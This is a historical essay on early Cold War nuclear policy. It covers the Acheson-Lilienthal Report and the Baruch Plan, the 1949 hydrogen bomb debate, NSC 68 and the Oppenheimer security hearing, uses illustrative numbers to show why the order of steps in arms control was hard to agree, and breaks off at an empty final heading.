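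Many officials took both crises as proof that firmness worked. Whether the bomb contributed is much less clear. The United States still had only a handful of bombs, and although Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, historians have found no evidence of one.

Winston Churchill, by then out of office, stated the rival framing in a very pure form at Fulton, Missouri, on 5 March 1946. He said that nobody in any country slept less well because knowledge of the bomb was mostly in American hands, but that people would not have slept so soundly if a communist or fascist state had held it instead.

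### How well the premises have held up

Stalin wanted to expand Soviet power, but mostly where he thought the risk was low. Historians who have worked in the Soviet archives since 1991 have found no plan to invade Western Europe. John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), still holds Stalin chiefly responsible for the Cold War. Melvyn Leffler, in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), puts more weight on American fears and ambitions, and shows that officials in Washington did not expect a Soviet attack in the late 1940s. They worried more that poverty and disorder would bring communists to power. But communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 with Soviet support, and in 1950 Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South.

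Stalin's record of keeping agreements was mixed. He promised free elections in Poland and then allowed Polish communists to rig them, but he kept largely out of the civil war in Greece, as he had agreed with Churchill. The best evidence that Moscow could not be trusted to keep agreements comes from much later. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. That treaty had no inspectors, so this supports those who insisted on verification more than those who thought every agreement with Moscow was worthless.

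Western planners in the late 1940s usually credited the Soviet Union with about 175 divisions. Matthew Evangelista, in *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982), argued that only about a third were at full strength and that Soviet forces had fallen from more than 11 million men in 1945 to under 3 million in 1948. Phillip Karber and Jerald Combs replied in 1998 that the estimates were more accurate than he suggested. The Soviet Union had probably kept enough of an advantage to overrun much of Western Europe, since Western forces there were so weak.

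But atomic superiority did not necessarily protect Western Europe. In 1950 American planners doubted that even a completely successful atomic attack on the Soviet Union would prevent its army from occupying the region. The threat of atomic retaliation might deter an invasion, but the West needed troops to stop one.

### Secrecy and loyalty

The spy cases hurt the scientists' movement because they were evidence against the Soviet Union and because they made the scientists' own proposals look suspicious. International control required sharing atomic knowledge with other countries, including the Soviet Union, and a worried member of Congress could see this as much like what Nunn May had done.

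In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal civilian employees. The Atomic Energy Act already required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to investigate anyone who would have access to secret atomic information. Physicists who wanted to keep working in the field therefore had reason to be careful about which petitions they signed and which meetings they attended. Edward Condon had advised McMahon's committee on civilian control. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called him one of the weakest links in American atomic security but produced no evidence that he had been disloyal. Officials cleared him several times, but he spent years defending himself and left the government in 1951.

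Secrecy also made the debate unequal. A general could say that classified information supported him, but scientists without clearance could not examine it and those with clearance could not quote it. D. F. Fleming's history *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* argues that belief in "atomic secrets" did much to spread the mania about internal security.

### The Soviet test

In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, admitted in a speech reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Defence Against Atomic Attack* that the test had come sooner than the military expected. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had assumed it had until 1952.

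Some people saw the Soviet test as a reason to try harder for international control. Fleming records that the Senate majority leader said the future of civilization might depend on it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), members at the Brookhaven laboratory proposed that the United States stop presenting its plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. But within the government, the test mostly increased demand for a bigger weapon. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the hydrogen bomb decision, quotes a State Department official who told the Cabinet that "we are in a straight race with the Russians".

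Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, had worked on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", during the war. Between 1947 and 1949, though, only three senior physicists spent any time on it, for a total of eleven months, and on 23 August 1949 Teller himself put it last on a list of subjects for a meeting. The idea was still unproven that autumn, but it became urgent because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, not because of any technical advance.

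On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a "quantum jump", if necessary with as much money and talent as the first atomic bomb had taken. Five days later the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told McMahon that the Soviet Union might already be ahead on the hydrogen bomb. One of their reasons was that Pyotr Kapitza, a Russian, was an expert in a relevant field. But Kapitza had quarrelled with the head of the Soviet bomb project and was living in disgrace at his country house. Other Soviet physicists had been working on hydrogen bomb designs since at least 1948, however, so the concern was more justified than this evidence suggested.

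Teller wrote to his colleagues that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". He had argued in 1945 that nobody could prevent the weapon and that international control would be more stable if governments knew the worst that science could do.

### The General Advisory Committee's report

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, though he also saw dangers in relying on it. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The Nobel laureates Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi began the meeting in favour of going ahead. Conant opposed it on moral grounds, and Galison and Bernstein credit him with moving the others. By the last day,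 nobody present supported an all-out effort.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, or Super, but wanted more work on battlefield atomic weapons, a new reactor, and studies of how to produce more bomb material. It gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but objected to its almost unlimited size. A typical hydrogen bomb would destroy hundreds of square miles, so it would have little use except against cities and would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

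The members disagreed about what to do next. In one annex, Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a Super, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They also thought the United States could set an example by holding back, and so put some limit on the totality of war.

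In the other annex, Fermi and Rabi wanted the President to say that it was wrong to develop the hydrogen bomb and to invite other countries to pledge not to. They thought the United States could check such a pledge without inspectors, since a hydrogen bomb needs a full test and instruments outside the Soviet Union would very probably detect one. This was an early version of an idea that later made arms control easier, which is to limit what the other side can detect from a distance.

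Both annexes treat the hydrogen bomb itself as the threat, since their signers would have worried about it even if only the United States had it. The majority wrote that people everywhere would see a hydrogen bomb in American hands as an intolerable threat to the human race. But they applied this framing only to the hydrogen bomb, and still treated American atomic bombs as protection against the Soviet Union.

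Galison and Bernstein find gaps in the committee's reasoning. The members had supported slow work on the Super since early 1947 and did not explain why they now opposed it. The two groups also did not say why they disagreed about whether the United States would need the Super if the Soviets had one. A plausible explanation for the members' change of position is that they could put off the moral question while the research project was small, but not once they faced a demand for a crash programme.

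### The replies

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over the Super. In *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman* (Lilienthal 1949), David Lilienthal wrote that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap solution to their security problems, and that the Super would make this worse. His ally Henry Smyth, a physicist, pointed out that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than one to go ahead.

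Strauss tried to corner Smyth with written questions. He asked whether the Soviets could probably build a Super and whether they might try, and Smyth wrote "yes" to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could safely go without one. Smyth answered, "I don't know," and asked whether the country could safely live with the international situation for which it was partly responsible.

Truman received a range of advice in November 1949:

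| Adviser | Advice on the hydrogen bomb | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, Conant and four others | Never build it | Nothing, not even a Soviet one |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it and invite others to do the same | A Soviet refusal |
| Lilienthal, Smyth and Sumner Pike | Do not build it for now, and say so publicly | For Smyth, the failure of new talks on control |
| Gordon Dean and Strauss, jointly | Approach Moscow secretly about control, then build it if that fails | Soviet agreement |
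| McMahon | Build it as fast as possible and press publicly for control | An enforceable agreement |
| The Joint Chiefs | Find out urgently whether it will work | No condition given |

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, gave the clearest answer to the scientists. Fermi and Rabi had written that the hydrogen bomb's existence was a danger to humanity. Strauss replied that the danger "does not reside in its physical nature but in human behavior". He argued that if the United States renounced the bomb, probably only the Soviet Union would have it, and he did not expect moral arguments to restrain "a government of atheists". He also disputed the commission's concern that about ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, citing new studies that put the number at many hundreds.

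The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession of the bomb "intolerable" and said military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections. They had thought less about what it was for. When the advisory committee questioned Bradley in October, he said its main value would be psychological.

The longest reply came from McMahon, in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*. He asked how the Super could be both uniquely terrible and of doubtful military value. He estimated that matching one hydrogen bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take 143 atomic bombs, and he saw no moral line between the two. He noticed that some scientists who had correctly predicted an early Soviet atomic bomb were now sure that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was a long way off. He thought it strange that people who had demanded inspection since 1946 would now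 accept a "mere paper pledge".

The last two criticisms are fair, although Fermi and Rabi were relying on detection as well as on the pledge. One answer to the first is that a second way to destroy a city adds little for a country that can already destroy it, but may greatly increase the danger to everyone else. McMahon acknowledged the claim that only two or three Soviet cities were large enough to need a Super. The United States had more big cities, many of them ports where a bomb could arrive by ship, so it had more to lose if both countries had the weapon.

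The dispute was largely about whether American restraint would affect the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that the Soviets would not build the hydrogen bomb if the Americans did not. He had no good evidence for this. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity.

McMahon is hard to place in either camp. He had led the fight for civilian control, he agreed that arms races lead to war, and he wanted Truman to use the horror of the new bomb to rally world support for inspection. But he put building the bomb ahead of reaching an agreement, as Truman would do.

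### Truman's decision

Of the advisers, Secretary of State Dean Acheson had the most open view. According to *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff, Department of State* (1949), on 3 November he suggested a pause of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary", while the United States tried to reach an agreement. By January he had given up the idea. He reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

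Kennan, who had explained Soviet hostility to Washington, was now on the other side of the argument. He warned at the same meeting that American strategy was becoming tied to the bomb because conventional forces were so weak. In January 1950 he wrote a long paper urging the government to reconsider its reliance on atomic weapons and try again for international control. He still believed Stalin's government was hostile, but he did not think its hostility made the bomb a good answer.

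Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*, objected that a draft of the paper treated the bomb as morally different from other weapons. He argued that the way to prevent atomic war was to prevent war. He also said he had always assumed that, even if Moscow accepted the existing plan for international control, the West would insist on large cuts in the Soviet army before carrying it out. Fear of the Soviet army thus added a condition to international control that went beyond atomic energy.

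Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short. By one participant's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said there was no choice.

In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced only that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the order behind the announcement also covered a programme for delivering the bomb. The advisory committee and the majority of the commission had wanted the government to tell the public what the weapon could do. The public had heard about it mainly through a senator's careless remark on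 television, and could not debate the choice before Truman made it. Two days after the announcement, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviets secrets from Los Alamos. In March Truman approved a faster programme.

Herbert York, the first director of the second American weapons laboratory, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. The Soviet Union did not test a full-scale hydrogen bomb until November 1955. By November 1952 the United States had a fission bomb of about 500,000 tons of TNT, more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, so it could have waited for a Soviet test without losing its ability to retaliate. This argument is persuasive in hindsight, but Truman could not have known how events would turn out, and American intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first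 Soviet atomic bomb by several years.

### NSC 68 and international control

On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan as head of planning at the State Department, led the small group that wrote the resulting secret paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). Acheson later said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the government. The paper remained the basic statement of American strategy for several years.

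Much of *NSC 68*, written by Nitze's group, describes a Soviet "design" for world domination, in language that leaves little room for compromise. The chapter on atomic weapons is calmer, and concludes that the United States would benefit in the long term if atomic weapons were eliminated from national arsenals. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, of which perhaps half would reach their targets. Each side might then be tempted to strike first, so two large arsenals could act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war". The Franck committee had made nearly the same point in 1945.

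The group then concluded that international control could at best ensure that no war began with a surprise atomic attack, and give warning if a country cheated. It could not prevent the use of atomic weapons in a long war, because the two sides would start making them again. To gain much time after a warning, governments would have to destroy every plant that could make large amounts of bomb material, and so put off some peaceful uses of atomic energy. To be confident of a warning at all, they would need international ownership of the plants and inspectors free to go anywhere in the Soviet Union. The hydrogen bomb made these requirements stricter, because a small hidden stock of material could now do far more damage.

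Stalin's system depended on keeping the country closed, so it could not survive such inspection in its existing form. Effective control therefore required a change in the Soviet system, which the group thought only greater Western strength would bring about. Until then, it argued, the United States had to enlarge its atomic arsenal, and stockpile hydrogen bombs if they worked and added enough to its strength. The group also rejected a promise not to use atomic weapons first, because it thought Moscow would see this as weakness and American allies would see it as abandonment.

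This is how the paper could accept that the bomb was dangerous and still recommend more bombs. Each step is reasonable taken alone, but the argument does not deal with the danger of delay. The group noted that the Soviets would be able to hide more bomb material every year, so an early agreement would be safer than a late one. Yet it proposed to wait for a change that might take decades, while the remedy became steadily harder to apply.

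NSC 68 also treated almost nothing as evidence against its view of Moscow. It said that, for the time being, an offer to negotiate a general settlement could be "only a tactic", useful for winning public support for rearmament. It added that if the Soviets unexpectedly accepted effective control of both atomic and conventional arms without changing their other policies, the United States would have to consider very carefully whether it could agree. The treaties of 1963 and 1972 showed that the two countries could make useful agreements without the Soviet system changing fundamentally, though the treaties demanded much less than the control Nitze's group had in mind.

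Some officials challenged the paper at the time. Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, doubted that world domination was the Kremlin's basic aim and thought Soviet leaders cared most about keeping their regime in power. Willard Thorp, an economist at the department, objected to the claim that the Soviet Union was closing the economic gap, since by the paper's own figures the United States produced about four times as much.

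NSC 68 also called for larger conventional forces so that the West would depend less on atomic weapons, a goal Kennan and Conant shared. The proposal was expensive and might not have been carried out if North Korea had not invaded the South in June 1950. Both the army and the atomic arsenal then grew. According to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*, the request for the armed services was under $13 billion that spring, and defence spending passed $60 billion in 1951.

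### The Oppenheimer hearing

By 1953 opposition to the hydrogen bomb had become evidence in a security case. William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, wrote to the FBI that November that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. In December the Atomic Energy Commission, now under Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's access to secret information. Most of the charges concerned his ties to communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which the government had known about for years. One charge concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and after.

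The hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct on the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result four to one, with Smyth dissenting. The majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and denied that his views on the hydrogen bomb had counted against him.

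Galison and Bernstein warn that the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing makes the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb look too much like a fight between two fixed camps, since most of the leading scientists had changed their minds at least once. The formal grounds for revoking Oppenheimer's clearance probably mattered less to scientists advising the government in 1954 than the fact that lawyers had spent weeks questioning him about advice he had given in secret, at the government's request. The government did not reverse the decision until 2022, 55 years after his death.

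## International control on trial: the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American government turned the atomic scientists' argument into a formal offer to the Soviet Union. It proposed that a world body take over the most dangerous parts of atomic energy, and that the United States eventually give up its bombs. The first version, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March, followed the weapon framing fairly closely. The second, the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations in June, added conditions that came more from fear of the Soviet Union.

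The talks took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada proposed such a body in November 1945, and the General Assembly created it without a dissenting vote on 24 January 1946. Its members were the eleven countries on the Security Council, plus Canada. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) describes a trade made in Moscow in December 1945. The Soviet Union got a Commission that answered to the Security Council, where it had a veto, and the United States got an agreement that the work would proceed by stages, so that it would not have to reveal its secrets at the start. The talks later stalled over both the veto and the stages.

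### Why inspection alone would not do

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, to prepare the American position. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants, although Groves would have preferred his own advisers. David Lilienthal, who then ran a federal electricity and dam-building agency, chaired the consultants. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they had been far apart at first and had expected only to list alternatives. They agreed on a plan after a month.

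The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that a ban on atomic bombs would fail if it relied only on national promises and inspections. Power stations and bombs need much the same mines, refineries and reactors, so inspectors would have to follow the material through every step and guess what each government meant to do with it. This would take many foreign inspectors, whose presence would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Good scientists would not want to spend their careers policing others, and without them the inspectorate would fall behind the technology.

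The consultants also thought that countries running their own atomic plants would suspect one another, and that suspicion would push some of them into secret programmes. In a passage from Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they wrote, without naming any nations, that the hazards of atomic war would be very great as long as nations competed in this field at all. This is the weapon framing, because the danger they describe would exist even if the Soviet Union had an ordinary government.

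### How the Authority would have worked

The consultants wanted an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to do the dangerous work itself:

1. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium, take ownership of the ore and run the mines.
2. It would own and operate the plants that concentrate uranium for bombs and the reactors that make plutonium. The United States would hand over its own plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.
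3. It would license countries to run research reactors and power stations. For these it would supply "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive meant to stop it from exploding.
4. It would do its own research, including research on bombs, so that it could recognize a new way of making them before anybody used it.
5. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that none would have a large lead if the system broke down.

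The great advantage of this scheme was that violations would be easy to recognize. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any national uranium mine was illegal, and nobody had to prove that it was meant for bombs. The Authority would still have to look for hidden mines and plants, but the consultants believed that a secret programme large enough to be a threat would be too big to hide.

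A government could also break the rules openly by seizing an Authority plant on its own territory. Wu quotes a member of the group who imagined this happening in "Ruritania". The ruler sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and tells his scientists to remove the additive from the fuel and produce a bomb, which takes them about a year. The other member countries ask what happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer and go to war with conventional weapons, attacking the seized plant first. The consultants estimated that any country would need roughly a year to make enough bombs to be a significant threat. In that time, other countries could take over the plants on their own soil, which was one reason to spread the plants among countries.

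The consultants promised no more than this. In an extract reprinted by Atomic Archive, they said the plan's security lay in averting a surprise atomic attack. Acheson and Conant called the plan a warning device. It also kept some deterrence, since a government tempted to cheat would know that its rivals could respond before it had an arsenal.

But spreading the plants would have brought the Soviet Union closer to a bomb if the system collapsed. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no large plants for making bomb material, so the Authority would have had to build some there to give it a fair share. Baruch told the United Nations that another country might need several years to produce a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months, or less with secret preparation, if it seized a working plant. Somebody who mainly feared the bomb could accept this risk to end the arms race, but it was a serious drawback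 for anybody who mainly feared the Soviet Union.

### Denatured fuel

The consultants hoped that countries could safely run their own nuclear power stations if the fuel was denatured, or mixed with an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs. The Franck committee had also suggested denaturing. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the additive, but thought this would take a large and easily noticed effort.

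Critics attacked the idea of denaturing as soon as the State Department published the report on 28 March. Groves called together leading scientists from the bomb project to examine it, according to a 9 April press release reproduced in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The New York Times headline the next day was "Denaturing Guard on Atom Not Sure". Baruch later told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

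The critics were mostly right. Today's nuclear power stations run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, but a country with a separation plant can concentrate it. Plutonium from power reactors can still be used in weapons. Without reliable denaturing, the Authority would have had to run or closely watch every power reactor in the world, and to do so it would have needed much of the large inspection force the consultants were trying to avoid.

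### The order of the steps

Only the United States had bombs, yet the consultants' first draft hardly discussed when it would give them up. Bush objected that, with the American army going home, giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted the report to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan. They added a section on stages anyway, because they expected somebody else to write it if they did not.

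Acheson's committee went further in its covering letter, which outlined four stages for releasing information. The United States would first explain enough for other governments to judge the proposals. It would share most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, and industrial methods when the Authority was ready to produce material. It would not reveal how to build a bomb until the last stage. The committee estimated that the first release might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. The United States could also keep making bombs after the Authority opened, until its own government decided to stop.

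The weapon framing thus determined the final arrangement, in which no country would own a bomb or the means to make one, while the rival framing determined the order of the steps toward it. At one meeting McCloy suggested that the plan might also help change the Soviet Union's closed society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think atomic negotiations could settle the wider quarrel with Moscow.

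### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Baruch on 18 March 1946, the day after Acheson signed the covering letter. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. Congress trusted him, and no agreement could take effect without its consent. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report others had written. He chose his own team, mostly from business. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to stay on under him, partly to be free to criticize him.

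Baruch's speech of 14 June, the text of which is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority, its research and its management of dangerous plants. He made these changes:

- **Punishment.** The consultants had left governments to decide what to do after a warning. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five kinds of violation, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work.
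- **The veto.** No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.
- **Mining.** The Authority would have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, and need not own every mine. Companies and governments could keep digging under its supervision.
- **Stages.** Baruch took these over from Acheson's committee, but he added that the United States would stop making bombs only when the whole system was working and the punishments were in place.

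The change on mining had little to do with either framing. Mining executives had lobbied Baruch, his mining engineer doubted that an international body could manage all the world's deposits, and one of his deputies thought international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise.

Baruch put far more weight on punishment than the Acheson-Lilienthal Report did. He thought the report's plan might give as little as three months' warning, and that Americans should know how little protection this was. He had first wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, but Byrnes refused. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable. Two of the three military chiefs Baruch consulted, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, also had doubts, but Truman sided with Baruch.

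Baruch's attack on the veto caused a lot of trouble and achieved very little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all made much the same criticism. A veto would not protect a great power that broke the treaty, because the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved. The UN Charter already allowed self-defence against an armed attack, and Baruch's own delegation suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. That would have served much of his purpose without changing the veto.

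Baruch's own government also disliked the kind of limit on the veto that he was asking others to accept. American officials had supported the veto in 1945 because they would not let the United Nations send American troops to fight without American consent. A Senate committee repeated in 1948 that none of the great powers would let their troops be used this way. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who wrote a history of the talks, complained that the veto clause let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend the Charter and say less about inspection.

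### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different proposal on 19 June. Governments would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. They would treat a violation as a crime against humanity, but each country would punish violators under its own laws. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to verify compliance. The permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto.

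This would have reversed the American order. Only the United States had bombs, so only it would have had to destroy any. The Soviet Union could have signed and continued its secret bomb project, because inspections would not yet have begun. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought the proposal was too vague to count as a plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow made the proposal for propaganda, did not expect Washington to accept it, and perhaps also hoped to learn more about the American programme.

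The language of each proposal is often a poor guide to whom it protected:

| Clause | Framing it mainly served | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Authority owns the dangerous plants | Weapon | It would restrict the United States for good, even if no rival ever cheated |
| Plants spread among countries | Weapon | It treats every country as a possible violator |
| American bombs go last | Rival | It insures Americans against Soviet cheating |
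| Punishment without a veto | Weapon in its wording, rival in practice | It covers any violator, but Americans expected a Soviet one and had most of the votes |
| Companies and states keep mining | Neither | It protects property |
| Gromyko's three-month deadline | Weapon in its wording, rival in practice | It disarms only the United States |
| Gromyko's defence of the veto | Rival, with the United States as the rival | It protects the Soviet Union from a hostile majority |

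### Who goes first: an illustration

An example with invented numbers illustrates why the order of the steps was so hard to settle. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to Moscow, but Moscow must reveal its uranium deposits and atomic sites before Washington gives anything up. Revealing them leaves Moscow worse off by 4 whatever happens next, since American bombers could use the information. Moscow therefore gains 10 − 4 = 6 overall if Washington then carries out its side, and loses 4 if Washington stops.

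Let *p* be the probability, in Moscow's opinion, that Washington will finish. Moscow expects to gain from accepting only if

10*p* − 4 > 0,

which means that *p* must be above 0.4, or 40%. If Moscow puts the chance at 35%, it will refuse an agreement that it would like to see completed. It will do so even if Washington is entirely sincere, because the calculation depends on what Moscow believes.

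Wallace made this objection without mathematics. He wrote that the Soviet Union's two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was "asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately", after which the United States would decide whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped partway through without losing much. Wallace's criticism became public in September 1946, during a wider dispute over policy towards Moscow, and Truman dismissed him that month.

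A more even exchange would have helped. Suppose that Washington gives up something worth 2 to Moscow when Moscow opens its sites, and that this forms part of the 10. A failed agreement then leaves Moscow only 2 worse off, and the condition becomes 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 4 > 0. Moscow now needs to believe the chance of completion is above 25%. But Washington would have to take a risk of its own. American negotiators never said at which stage the United States would give up its bombs. When the Soviets asked, the Americans replied that it would happen once the safeguards provided security for everyone, which did little to raise Moscow's estimate of the chance of completion.

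Gromyko's sequence, with disarmament before inspection, put Washington in a worse version of the same position. If Washington values an agreement at 10 and loses 8 by destroying its bombs first, it needs to be more than 80% sure that proper inspection will follow. The Soviets themselves acknowledged that nobody could guarantee that an agreement on control would follow the one on disarmament.

### How much inspection: a second illustration

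The order of the steps would not have mattered if the two sides could not agree on where the steps should lead. If inspection were rated from 0 (none) to 10 (foreigners can go anywhere at any time), Washington might need at least 7 to be confident of finding a secret bomb plant soon enough. Moscow might accept at most 4, because beyond that the inspectors would learn enough about its defences and industry to leave it open to attack. The two sides could not then agree on any level of inspection.

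Greater trust in American promises would not solve this problem. In the first illustration, Moscow worries that Washington will not fully carry out the agreement. Here, even a fully implemented agreement is too dangerous for Moscow, because inspectors would keep gathering information for as long as it lasted. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analysed this trade-off between transparency and security in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and Zaidi and Dafoe apply it to 1946.

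The Commission's records fit the illustration quite well. Its majority wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" throughout every member country. In 1947 the majority tried to make this access more acceptable with 21 detailed proposals on inspections and surveys, including rules on when inspectors would need a warrant. The Soviets would accept only periodic visits to plants that a government had declared. Their proposals barely covered hidden plants, which were the Americans' greatest worry.

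Gromyko defended this position by appealing to sovereignty, but the Soviet government also had practical reasons for secrecy. The historian Adam Ulam, quoted by Wu, argued that it cared less about hiding its police state, which was no secret by 1947, than about hiding how weak the war had left the country. If he was right, inspectors could have damaged Soviet security just by honestly reporting what they saw.

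The consultants had tried to reduce the amount of inspection that control required. They partly succeeded, since an Authority that ran the dangerous plants would not have to inspect them from outside, though it would still need a way to search for hidden ones. But running the plants would itself be intrusive, because it would put foreign managers permanently inside Soviet industry. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

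Better long-range detection, of the kind Fermi and Rabi counted on in 1949, could have helped by lowering the 7 in the illustration. But a secret uranium plant in 1946 gave off no signal comparable to that of a hydrogen bomb test.

### The vote of December 1946

The talks made no progress that summer. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, which is unlikely to have made its offer more convincing. Later that month Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

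The delegates then turned to a committee of scientists. In the autumn it reported no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, but it had deliberately left politics out. The Soviet member called even this conclusion hypothetical, because almost all the information came from the United States. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who had seemed conciliatory when he arrived in New York, attacked the plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly.

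At the end of December, Baruch's side won a vote on a report based largely on the American proposals, with ten countries in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Secondary accounts differ on where the vote took place. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council and say that people understood the abstentions as an effective veto, while Wu places it in the Atomic Energy Commission.

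Wu is right, because the ten votes and two abstentions add up to twelve, which was the number of members on the Commission, while the Security Council had only eleven. The UN documents also fit this account. The Commission sent its report to the Council on 31 December, and the Council first acted on it on 10 March 1947. In its resolution, the Council treated any agreement so far as preliminary and asked for a second report. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the vote to 31 December, though other accounts put it a day earlier.

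The Soviet Union abstained on the Baruch Plan in 1946 rather than vetoing it. The abstention blocked nothing in the Commission, which could only make recommendations. The Soviet Union used its veto in the summer of 1948, when the Security Council voted on whether to approve the Commission's three reports. By then the veto made little difference, because the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation, even with ten votes in its favor.

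Baruch resigned after the December vote, but the talks went on. In 1947 the Soviets proposed that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans held to Baruch's position. Bechhoefer thought they should have asked which cases the Soviets meant, since the question might have moved the argument away from the Security Council's veto.

Another Soviet amendment that year called for the destruction of all finished and unfinished bombs. The American delegate replied that taking a bomb apart was not the real issue, because a government could put the same uranium or plutonium into a new one. He wanted to discuss control of the material, but the Soviet delegate refused to discuss it separately from destroying the weapons. The delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. In May 1948 the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse, and its work stopped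 the following year.

### Did the Americans mean it?

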